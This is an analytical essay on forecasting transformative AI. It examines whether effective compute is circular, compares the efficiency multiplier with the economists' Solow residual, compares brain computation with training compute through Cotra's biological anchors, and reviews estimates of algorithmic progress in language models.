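The evidence on openness is better than the evidence on other features of institutions. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. The true share may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. Published research saved DeepSeek a lot of exploration, but there is no comparable measurement of how much progress slows when leading laboratories stop publishing.

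Barnett and Josephson disagree about how US limits on chip sales will affect algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett expects little slowdown, because those countries already have enough chips for most of the experiments in the catalogue. Josephson expects the limits to hold back the largest discoveries. DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with both predictions, since DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but far more than most of the innovations in the catalogue had needed, and nobody can observe what the same team would have built with unrestricted access.

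The evidence on research management is mostly anecdotal. Meta lists managing complexity, along with data and scale, as one of three key levers in building a good model, and its choice of a simpler network for Llama 3.1 shows how far such a judgement can set a developer back. The 41-fold spread within companies could reflect good and bad decisions, but also luck and specialisation. A proper test would give several teams the same compute and data under different managers. Without one, claims that a laboratory leads because of its culture or research taste rest largely on explanations people give after they know who is ahead.

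## The charge that effective compute is circular

Forecasters also usually calculate the efficiency multiplier after they know how good the models are. They compare a model's results with its training compute and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. Critics object that a multiplier derived from these results can't explain them, and that saying effective compute rose therefore only restates that models improved.

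Davidson's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* mentions a paradigm shift that could bring massive progress without a significant increase in effective compute. This confused one reader, who thought that a rise in capabilities was by definition a rise in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* supports that reading, since it defines effective FLOP by the level of performance reached.

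### Solving for the multiplier

Write capability as Y = F(M·C), where C is physical training compute, M is the efficiency multiplier, and F is a fixed curve that shows how the reference algorithm improves with compute. If F rises continuously and reaches Y at some point, exactly one value of M fits:

M = F⁻¹(Y) / C

F⁻¹(Y) is the compute the reference algorithm would need to reach Y. For any result Y, a forecaster can find an M that makes the equation true.

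Whitfill and colleagues, for example, use an estimate in which the time horizon rises as the 0.45th power of effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year, the multiplier depends on how much the horizon changes.

| Time horizon over the year | Growth in effective compute | Growth in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 1× | 0.2× |
| Doubles every 7 months | 14× | 2.8× |
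| Doubles every 3.5 months | 197× | 39× |

The middle row is METR's trend since 2019, and the bottom row is roughly the recent pace. A 39-fold gain in a year might mean that methods improved enormously, or that reinforcement learning changed how capability responds to compute, so that 0.45 is no longer the right exponent. The equation holds in both cases. It would also hold if models had stopped improving, in which case methods would appear to have become five times less efficient.

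M has no finite value when the old method's error levels off above the new method's, however much compute it gets. Some advances also aren't savings in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text, among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. A model that takes only text as input won't learn to read an X-ray however long it trains.

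The charge applies to multipliers that forecasters infer from the historical record, but not to gains that researchers measure by training models with the old and new methods side by side, because those experiments could have shown no gain. But nobody spends a frontier budget on an obsolete method, so most estimates for frontier models come from the historical record.

### How economists treated the same problem

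Economists have worked with a similar quantity since the 1950s. The Solow residual, named after Robert Solow, is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. In the form that Hall (1989), in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, tests, it is

θ = g_Q − a·g_N − (1 − a)·g_K

where g_Q, g_N and g_K are the growth rates of output, labour and capital, and a is labour's share of revenue. If output grows by 4 per cent, labour by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent, and a is 0.7, the residual is 2.4 per cent. Taking logarithms of the formula for M gives the same kind of subtraction, log M = log F⁻¹(Y) − log C, with compute as the only input.

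The residual was embarrassingly large. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, found that net output per person had roughly quadrupled between the 1870s and around 1950. A combined index of labour and capital per person had risen by only 14 per cent, so productivity must have risen by about 250 per cent. Since economists knew little about what causes productivity to rise, Abramovitz called this "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

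Abramovitz also warned that the usual statistics probably understated the inputs. They counted hours of work without allowing for the falling share of teenagers and old men in the workforce, and they left education and research out of capital. Such omissions make the residual larger. Similarly, a forecaster who counts FLOP as the only input attributes the contributions of expert-written training data and better researchers to the multiplier.

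Later work often tried to attribute the residual to particular causes. Economists adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, and treated past spending on research as a kind of capital. Griliches (1994) writes in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that research had a real effect, but one too small to account for most of the residual. More recent models, which Hulten describes in *Growth Accounting*, let capital and productivity affect each other. Whitfill and colleagues do much the same for AI by letting compute for experiments produce better algorithms.

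Hall tested whether the residual measures productivity. If it does, it should be uncorrelated with anything that neither affects productivity nor responds to it. A rise in military spending, for instance, may increase demand for an industry's products without improving its technology, so it should leave the residual unchanged. In many US industries, the residual changed anyway. Hall concluded that this was probably mainly because firms had market power and increasing returns to scale, contrary to Solow's assumptions.

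A comparable test for AI would use changes in compute that are unrelated to a laboratory's methods, such as a delay at a chip factory. If the multiplier fell immediately after the delay, forecasters would have reason to think that their curve for compute was wrong and that the multiplier included the error. They would have to measure the multiplier soon after the delay, because a long shortage would limit researchers to fewer experiments and might also lead them to look for ways to use less compute.

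### Claims that could turn out to be false

The multiplier becomes informative when forecasters restrict the values it can take. Suppose researchers test ten models on five skills and already know the reference algorithm's curve for each skill. If each of the 50 results has its own multiplier, the multipliers can fit any data. If each model has only one multiplier, ten numbers have to fit all 50 results, and they may fail to. If the multiplier must also grow at a constant rate from a known starting value, the growth rate is the only number that can be adjusted to fit the results.

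Forecasts commonly depend on four such restrictions.

| Claim about the multiplier | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| It is the same for every skill | One change of method saves ten times the compute in coding and none in prose |
| It does not depend on compute | The same change saves 3× in a small run and 30× in a large one |
| It grows smoothly over time | It stalls or jumps by more than the measurement error |
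| It predicts models nobody has trained yet | The next large run falls outside the range forecast for it |

Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over an older network design grew with compute, which counts against a strict version of the second claim. Forecasters can respond by letting M vary with C. The revised claim is still testable if they say in advance how M varies, but if they choose a new relationship after each experiment, they can again fit any result.

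The claim of smooth growth is hard to test because the data are noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Nobody thinks software improves that fast, so one odd pair of models shouldn't refute the claim. But forecasters need to say how large a departure from smooth growth would refute it, because a wide enough margin of error would make it impossible to refute.

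### When coding improves and prose does not

Suppose a developer adds a large collection of programming exercises to its training data. The new model codes as well as the old recipe would have with ten times the compute, but writes no better prose. Its multiplier is 10 for coding and 1 for prose. A forecaster who wants a single number might average the two on a logarithmic scale, giving coding a weight of w:

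M = 10^w

Weighting coding and the other tests equally gives a multiplier of 3.2. The multiplier is 7.9 if coding makes up 90 per cent of the tests and 1.3 if it makes up 10 per cent. In the report's opening example, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the gap between multipliers of 1 and 10 equals 11 months of progress.

The right multiplier depends on what is being forecast. It is 10 for forecasting when AI will automate programming and 1 for questions about novels. For a job that needs both skills, it may be 1 even if the worker spends most of the day coding, because the model still can't do the writing. An average is useful only if the forecaster cares about a mix of tasks and can defend the weights.

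Because of this problem, Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities in their model of self-improving AI. AI could become much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

The contribution of better algorithms can also be estimated in working time saved, a measure that matters to employers, and this makes the charge of circularity harder to defend. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks to do either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8 per cent. Merali attributes 56 per cent of this reduction to compute and 44 per cent to algorithmic progress, using release dates as a proxy for the latter.

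The quality of the models' own output improved steadily with compute, but the work people produced with their help was no better with newer models than with older ones. If F is flat, no amount of extra compute would produce a better result, so a multiplier for the quality of assisted work has no meaningful value. Merali's participants used a plain chat interface with few tools, and quality might have risen with compute in a different set-up.

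Forecasters can also overstate progress when they multiply uneven gains over several years. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, gives the example of a farm whose apple harvest grows tenfold in 2022, followed by the same growth in oranges in 2023 and pears in 2024. Multiplying the three gains gives a thousandfold increase, but if the farm started with one tonne of each fruit, its total harvest grew only tenfold, from 3 tonnes to 30.

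Nesov accepts that reductions in the price of compute compound, since cheaper chips help with every later training run. But many improvements in methods help only with what matters at the time. Filtering web text, for example, helps less as compute grows, and training data that raises scores on one year's benchmarks may be irrelevant to the next year's. Nesov cites one direct comparison in which about six years of refinements to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly five, or 1.3× a year. This is far below the 3× or 4× a year in many forecasts, though the comparison left out mixture-of-experts designs and better training data.

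Others replied that many advances keep helping at larger scales, including the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The dispute is partly about how many improvements have gains that multiply when combined. Researchers can test this by combining changes and checking whether the joint gain equals the product of the separate gains. In Patel and Han's experiment with recipes and data, it fell well short.

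### Which scale of capability?

A forecaster needs a scale even to measure a single skill. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale shows how much better one AI model is than another. Benchmarks mostly show only which model is better, because their points, unlike degrees on a thermometer, don't mark equal intervals. Similarly, a pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is not necessarily 50 per cent better at maths than one who gets four.

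Effective compute partly avoids this problem. Replacing the capability scale Y with h(Y), where h is any increasing function, changes the reference curve to h(F). The old method still matches the new model at the same amount of compute, so M doesn't change. To find M, researchers need to know only when two models are equally good, not how far apart any others are. Lewis accepts that effective compute allows meaningful ratios of algorithmic efficiency, but points out that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

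When forecasters combine skills into one scale, changing the weights can change which models count as equally good. The performance level at which they compare models matters too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) warns that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models soon reach it with extra compute, while a hard target makes algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. The paper calculates that Hernandez and Brown's estimates of the pace of progress might vary by a factor of about ten, depending on the target.

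Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress in capabilities generally is about 10× a year, which would compound to ten-million-fold over seven years. Both could be right, since only the first measures progress toward a fixed target, but they would lead to very different forecasts.

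Forecasters also need the shape of the scale when they fit a statistical model or extend an old method's curve beyond any size that researchers have tried. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows how much this can depend on assumptions. It relates model m's score on benchmark b to the model's capability C_m and the benchmark's difficulty D_b:

score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

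In this formula, α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. With α_b equal to 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, a model level with it scores 50 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. The choice of curve determines how many units separate these scores. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about equally well, with an R² of about 0.87 against 0.86 for the S-shaped curve.

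Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad trend much. A bigger worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This could make steady progress look like the acceleration that the index shows in 2024. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the acceleration could also be real. But if a forecaster fits effective compute to the index, any distortion in the index will appear as software progress.

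Some critics would rather not use a single number. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, the spread of AI use and what people are willing to pay for it. These measures are slower and harder to collect. But a forecast of when AI can do a particular job needs some evidence of this kind anyway, because forecasters can't tell from effective compute alone how much of it the job requires.

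### Temperature, prices and productivity

Defenders can reply that people also had to construct many of the measures they now rely on. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way as they warm, and scientists had no independent measure of temperature to check them against. Over many rounds, they used theory and instruments to improve each other, and eventually got a scale that worked far beyond the range of any one liquid. Lewis considers whether AI measurement will develop in the same way, and suggests that the regularity of scaling laws may be a start.

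Early thermometers made from different materials roughly agreed, and the freezing and boiling points of water gave everyone fixed points. Measures of AI often disagree about the shape of progress, and AI has few fixed points. Effective compute would have better support if quite different tests kept giving the same multiplier, but the gains specific to coding and mathematics suggest that the multipliers will often differ.

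Price indices may be a closer comparison, since they also have to combine things that change at different rates. Until 1986, official US statistics treated computer prices as constant. The government then introduced an index that adjusted for improvements in quality and fell by about 15 per cent a year or more. Griliches reports that this change produced about a third of the apparent recovery in US manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. It also affected estimates of the return to industrial research. In his data on 143 industries for 1973 to 1989, the estimated return was 36 per cent with the computer industry included and 13 per cent without it.

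Griliches thought the index was a major advance, even though he objected to the government correcting one industry's prices while leaving similar industries alone. By the same reasoning, uneven progress in AI doesn't rule out a combined measure, but forecasters should publish the multiplier for each skill along with the weights. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) already uses estimates of algorithmic progress to adjust for quality when estimating total AI production in the United States, so any error in the multiplier will carry over into its measure of output.

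People keep using constructed measures that help them predict something. Effective compute can meet that standard if a forecaster chooses the reference algorithm, the tests and the growth rate of the multiplier before the next models appear. Cotra came close in 2020 by fixing the reference year and predicting how quickly efficiency would double. Later evidence could count against that prediction, and software seems to have improved much faster than that. Epoch AI, following Alexander, gives this as a reason why Cotra's original median date may have been more than a decade too late.

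## Whether brain computation can be compared with training computation

Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require, because the human brain is the only known system with the necessary abilities. Critics reply that brains and training runs use computation so differently that a figure for one is no basis for estimating the other.

### What a brain does in a second

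Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue in the eye, because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its input and output. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed two further layers of cells, which process the image and send the result to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 operations a second to do the same job. He then multiplied by 10,000 to scale up to the whole brain, which gives the 10^13 operations a second behind the 1988 forecast.

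Most later estimates count signals instead. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy on which Cotra drew, multiplied three numbers:

synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

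A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith put the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, although many earlier estimates had assumed about 100. A low rate is supported by a 2003 study, which calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith allowed one FLOP per spike at the low end, because a computer can model a spike's effect on the next neuron as a single addition, and 100 at the high end, to cover effects that unfold over time and details nobody has worked out. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it plausible that this would cover learning as well.

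The report compares this approach with three others.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between cells and the FLOP needed to model each one | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Functional | Find what a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scale up | 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second in earlier estimates |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy that erasing one bit can take | At most about 10^22 operations a second |
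| Communication | Estimate how fast the brain moves information, and assume the ratio of communication to arithmetic found in computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith gave Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure what copying the retina would take. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million cells that send signals out of the retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the entire brain. Carlsmith puts Moravec's total at 10^14, which implies a multiplier of 100,000.

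After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He called the science very far from settled.

### From a second to a training run

The simplest way to turn this into a training figure is to multiply by the length of a life:

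10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra took a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to reach peak productivity. Cotra thought the result was far too low for AI and raised it about a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more practice than people. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's model for playing the video game StarCraft, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already have bought in 2020, since someone would probably have built transformative AI if those amounts were enough. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

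The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all animals since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago, rather than during a single life. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was a tiny worm performing 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of this anchor and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

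Cotra put most weight on three neural network anchors, which take only the size of the model from the brain:

training FLOP = F × H × n

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds in one training example, and n is the number of examples. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times the central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. A network that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and n is estimated from that parameter count using a scaling law.

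H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The effect of a change can show almost at once in a model that predicts the next word, but might take years to show in one that learns to run a company. With H at 32 seconds and n at about 3 × 10^13, the total is roughly 10^31 FLOP. Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible and called it the largest source of uncertainty.

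For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the same F but set the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. She also assumed a horizon of at least a year. The idea is that evolution searched for compact instructions that build a brain, and researchers might succeed in a similar search.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
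| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The table follows Cotra's own report because later accounts differ. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP for the neural network anchors. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, which shifts 5 per cent of the probability to a compute requirement seven orders of magnitude higher.

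An error in the estimate of brain computation produces a larger error in the estimate of training computation. A model with a larger F also has more parameters, and more parameters need more examples, so Cotra estimated that a tenfold change in F changes training compute about a hundredfold. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes a range of about eight for training, and uncertainty about the horizon widens it further.

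### Running, learning and inheriting

Moravec's estimate covered running a mind but not training one, and training can take far more computation. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The lifetime anchor partly addresses this objection, because a brain learns as it runs and the anchor's 10^24 FLOP covers both running and learning.

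But a lifetime count starts at birth, and Cotra suggests that babies may inherit some grasp of faces, of the structure of language and of how objects behave. This grasp evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime count of 10^24 includes none of the computation involved. Training could require 10^41 if AI developers had to repeat all of it, but might stay near 10^24 if they can supply the useful parts by hand. The biological evidence therefore leaves a range of 17 orders of magnitude, and Cotra's thousandfold adjustment is an admittedly somewhat arbitrary choice within it.

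Models need far more experience than people do. According to *Hostages* (2026), a person encounters perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, hundreds or thousands of times as many. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the extra text makes up for structure that people inherit or reflects a worse way of learning.

The genome limits how much people can inherit. It holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, and storing even one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take more than 10,000 times as much space. The genome therefore can't contain an adult's knowledge, only a plan for growing a brain that learns. This is the best argument for the genome anchor, but Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters for its computation. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, and Cotra calculated that if genome size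 determined the cost, a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does would have cost about $2 million. Several groups had tried and failed to build systems that learn like this.

Counts of training computation also leave out the years of research behind the network's design and training method, and the learning people did before they wrote the text a language model is trained on. We have no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the ones on the biological side.

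### Neurons do not perform FLOP

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its chemistry the simulation includes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a whole brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s if the model tracks populations of neurons and 10^43 FLOP/s if it tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on the subject mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

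Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, so his estimate doesn't require neurons to do arithmetic. He accepts that no single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to the brain, and compares looking for one to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. A process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out most of the molecules. This seems a good reason to dismiss the figure of 10^43 FLOP/s.

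It's harder to say how complicated the signalling is. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of good measurements of what the neurons do, rather than a shortage of FLOP. The same lack of measurements affects every estimate for the human brain.

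FLOP/s also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, reported that its synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

### How much does one neuron compute?

The strongest evidence for a much higher number comes from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2021. They took a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. As Carlsmith describes the preprint, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

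Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of activity:

2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is two million times the central estimate of 10^15, and it doesn't yet include learning.

Other researchers have found that single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) describes work by Aizenbud and colleagues in which one neuron solves XOR, the task of responding only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A standard artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, can't do this by itself.

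The figure of 2 × 10^21 is probably too high, though. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a more thorough search would find a smaller network. Their network also imitated a computer model of a neuron rather than a living one, and they asked for more precision than the brain may need. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work even though a supercomputer can predict it. Similarly, the size of a network that can predict a neuron doesn't necessarily measure what the neuron contributes.

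In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, however, Lynn (2025) found that models equivalent to simple artificial neurons explained most of the variability in neurons' activity in recordings from several brain regions and species. These models treat each input to a neuron separately and ignore how inputs combine.

Both results could be true, because Beniaguev and colleagues tried to match a simulated neuron's responses to arbitrary inputs, while Lynn looked at what real neurons did with the inputs they received. A cell may be capable of elaborate calculations it rarely performs. Ordinary activity seems the better guide to what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and that favours the lower numbers. But "most of the variability" leaves some unexplained, and the remainder might matter for difficult tasks.

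### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky would reject the comparison even if neuroscientists agreed on how much computation the brain performs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. We can see that that inference would be absurd because we know how each uses energy. Brain cells burn sugar to pump ions, while chips push current through transistors. We know much less about how a brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will. Yudkowsky thinks that if we did know, comparing their computation would look just as absurd.

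Karnofsky replied that he would consider a forecast based on watts only if, among other things, AI improved systematically as it used more power, its power use were only now approaching the brain's, and there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions and power doesn't.

The history of computing mostly supports Karnofsky. Computers have drawn more than 20 watts since the 1940s, and what they can do at the same power has grown enormously. Energy matters to capability mainly because computation requires it. A model trained on a chip that uses half the energy does just as well, but halving the compute with the same method makes the model worse.

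A forecaster could still repair the energy comparison by converting joules to FLOP. A brain that draws 20 watts uses 2 × 10^10 joules over a billion seconds. That energy could run an Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 700 watts, for about 11 months, and the chip would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. The conversion depends on how many FLOP a chip performs per joule, which manufacturers publish. Comparing brains and chips by computation requires knowing how much ability each gets from a FLOP. Scaling laws partly describe this for neural networks, but nobody has measured it for the brain.

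Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here. Computation is a better measure than power, but comparing brains with AI models requires guessing an exchange rate between their computation. Cotra based the guess partly on other technologies, which typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and partly on comparisons between AI and animals. By these comparisons, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which Cotra found roughly consistent with how they performed. Alexander, told that AlphaStar was about as impressive as a honeybee, asked which ability the two were being compared on.

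### Fast chips and slow neurons

Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect the error to run in one direction. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises a face or a word. It compensates by doing a huge number of operations at once. A chip can take around a billion steps in a row each second. It can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks must therefore take far fewer operations on a chip than in a brain.

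This is a sound argument about the best possible program, but it doesn't show that anyone will find that program soon. The networks that developers train are rather like the brain in this respect, since they pass each word through about a hundred layers and do a vast number of multiplications in parallel within each layer. Reasoning models make more use of the chip's advantage because they write thousands of words in sequence before they answer.

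Yudkowsky added that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires, and took this as a sign that its software is inefficient too. Some readers disputed the number. The inference about software is more doubtful than the number, because a brain could waste energy on every operation and still run efficient software.

### How close does the match have to be?

Defenders can concede much of this, because two of their claims don't require a network to work like a brain. Carlsmith's figures show that a certain amount of computation would probably be enough with the right software, so the abilities themselves don't require a system that is astronomically expensive to run. Karnofsky adds that researchers can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so he treats the anchors as loose upper limits.

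A forecaster who wants a central estimate must also assume that networks and brains get roughly similar results from similar amounts of computation. Neuroscience offers some support for this assumption. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) reviews studies in which artificial networks learned algorithms like the brain's and had individual units that responded like real neurons. Researchers have found these similarities in brain areas that handle vision, hearing, planning and navigation.

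However, two systems can arrive at the same solution using very different amounts of computation. The same review discusses simple networks that perform the same function with quite different internal arrangements. The arrangement matches the function when training also penalises large connection strengths, which is roughly like limiting resources. So some of the resemblance between brains and networks may come from a shared pressure to use fewer resources, which would support the defenders' case, but these studies don't compare how many operations each needs.

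Defenders also point out that AI researchers borrow from the brain. Yudkowsky treats evolution and human research as separate searches with no reason to converge, but neural networks began as an imitation of neurons. This makes some resemblance in computing requirements more likely, though we still can't tell whether to expect a difference of a factor of ten or a factor of a million.

### After 10^24 FLOP

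The largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and 2023. Alexander wrote in 2022 that if the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. By mid-2025 the largest known run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| FLOP/s in the brain | FLOP in a lifetime | Largest known run, in lifetimes |
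|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^30 | 1/4,000 |

On every estimate in Carlsmith's main range, developers have used more than a lifetime's worth of brain computation to train a single model, but transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not followed so far. This is strong evidence against using the lifetime figure alone to estimate how much computation current methods need. Someone who accepts the highest estimate of how much neurons compute could still say that no developer has come close to the lifetime figure, which is one reason the dispute over single neurons matters.

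Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28 is in FLOP at 2020 efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, the mid-2025 training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which also exceeds that median. This further weakens the lifetime anchor but doesn't rule it out, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values. The brain is still proof of feasibility, since it starts with evolved structure that these models, which start from random numbers, lack.

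Running a model takes less computation than Cotra assumed. *Hostages* puts the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Cotra's 3 × 10^14. A network uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 10^12 parameters running at human reading speed, about four words a second, performs roughly 10^13 FLOP/s. That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a thousandth of Cotra's F. Yet models of about this size complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. The brain may spend much of its computation on sight and movement, which these tasks don't need, or the networks may be more efficient at this kind of work.

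These figures support Yudkowsky's claim that AI would use computation differently. A brain performs 10^9 times as much computation in 32 years as it does in a second. If the largest known run trained a model with 10^12 parameters, training took about 5 × 10^13 times as much computation as running the model for a second. A forecaster who correctly guessed that such a model would need 10^13 FLOP/s to run, and multiplied that by 32 years, would have underestimated its training compute by a factor of 50,000.

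## Whether past software progress can be measured

The forecast date depends on how fast software efficiency grows as well as on how much compute advanced AI needs. Published estimates of this growth for language models range from about 1.6× to about 60× a year. In the opening example, where physical compute grows fourfold a year and the gap is four orders of magnitude, the gap closes in 5 years at the slowest of these rates and in 1.7 years at the fastest.

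Researchers estimate past software progress in two ways. Some pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it. If the first model to reach some score took 10^24 FLOP, and a year later another reached it with 2 × 10^23, efficiency grew fivefold. Others fit one equation relating performance, compute and date to a large set of models, and estimate the rate of progress from the time terms. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". Each line is usually based on a handful of models. The equations use more of the data, but they give misleading results if the assumed relationship is wrong.

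### Halving every eight months

The standard baseline uses an equation. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, Ho and eight colleagues collected results for over 400 models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use. The team took the usual scaling law and let both of its error terms shrink steadily with time:

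L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b·t)

Here, t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods reduce each term when N and D stay the same. The team left out the floor, E, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

To get the same reduction in the second term from more data alone, D would have to grow at a rate of b/β. Likewise, N would have to grow at a/α. Compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add up:

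growth rate of the efficiency multiplier = a/α + b/β

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, which give a continuous growth rate of 0.96 a year, or about 2.6× a year. The paper's median estimate, from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data, is that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

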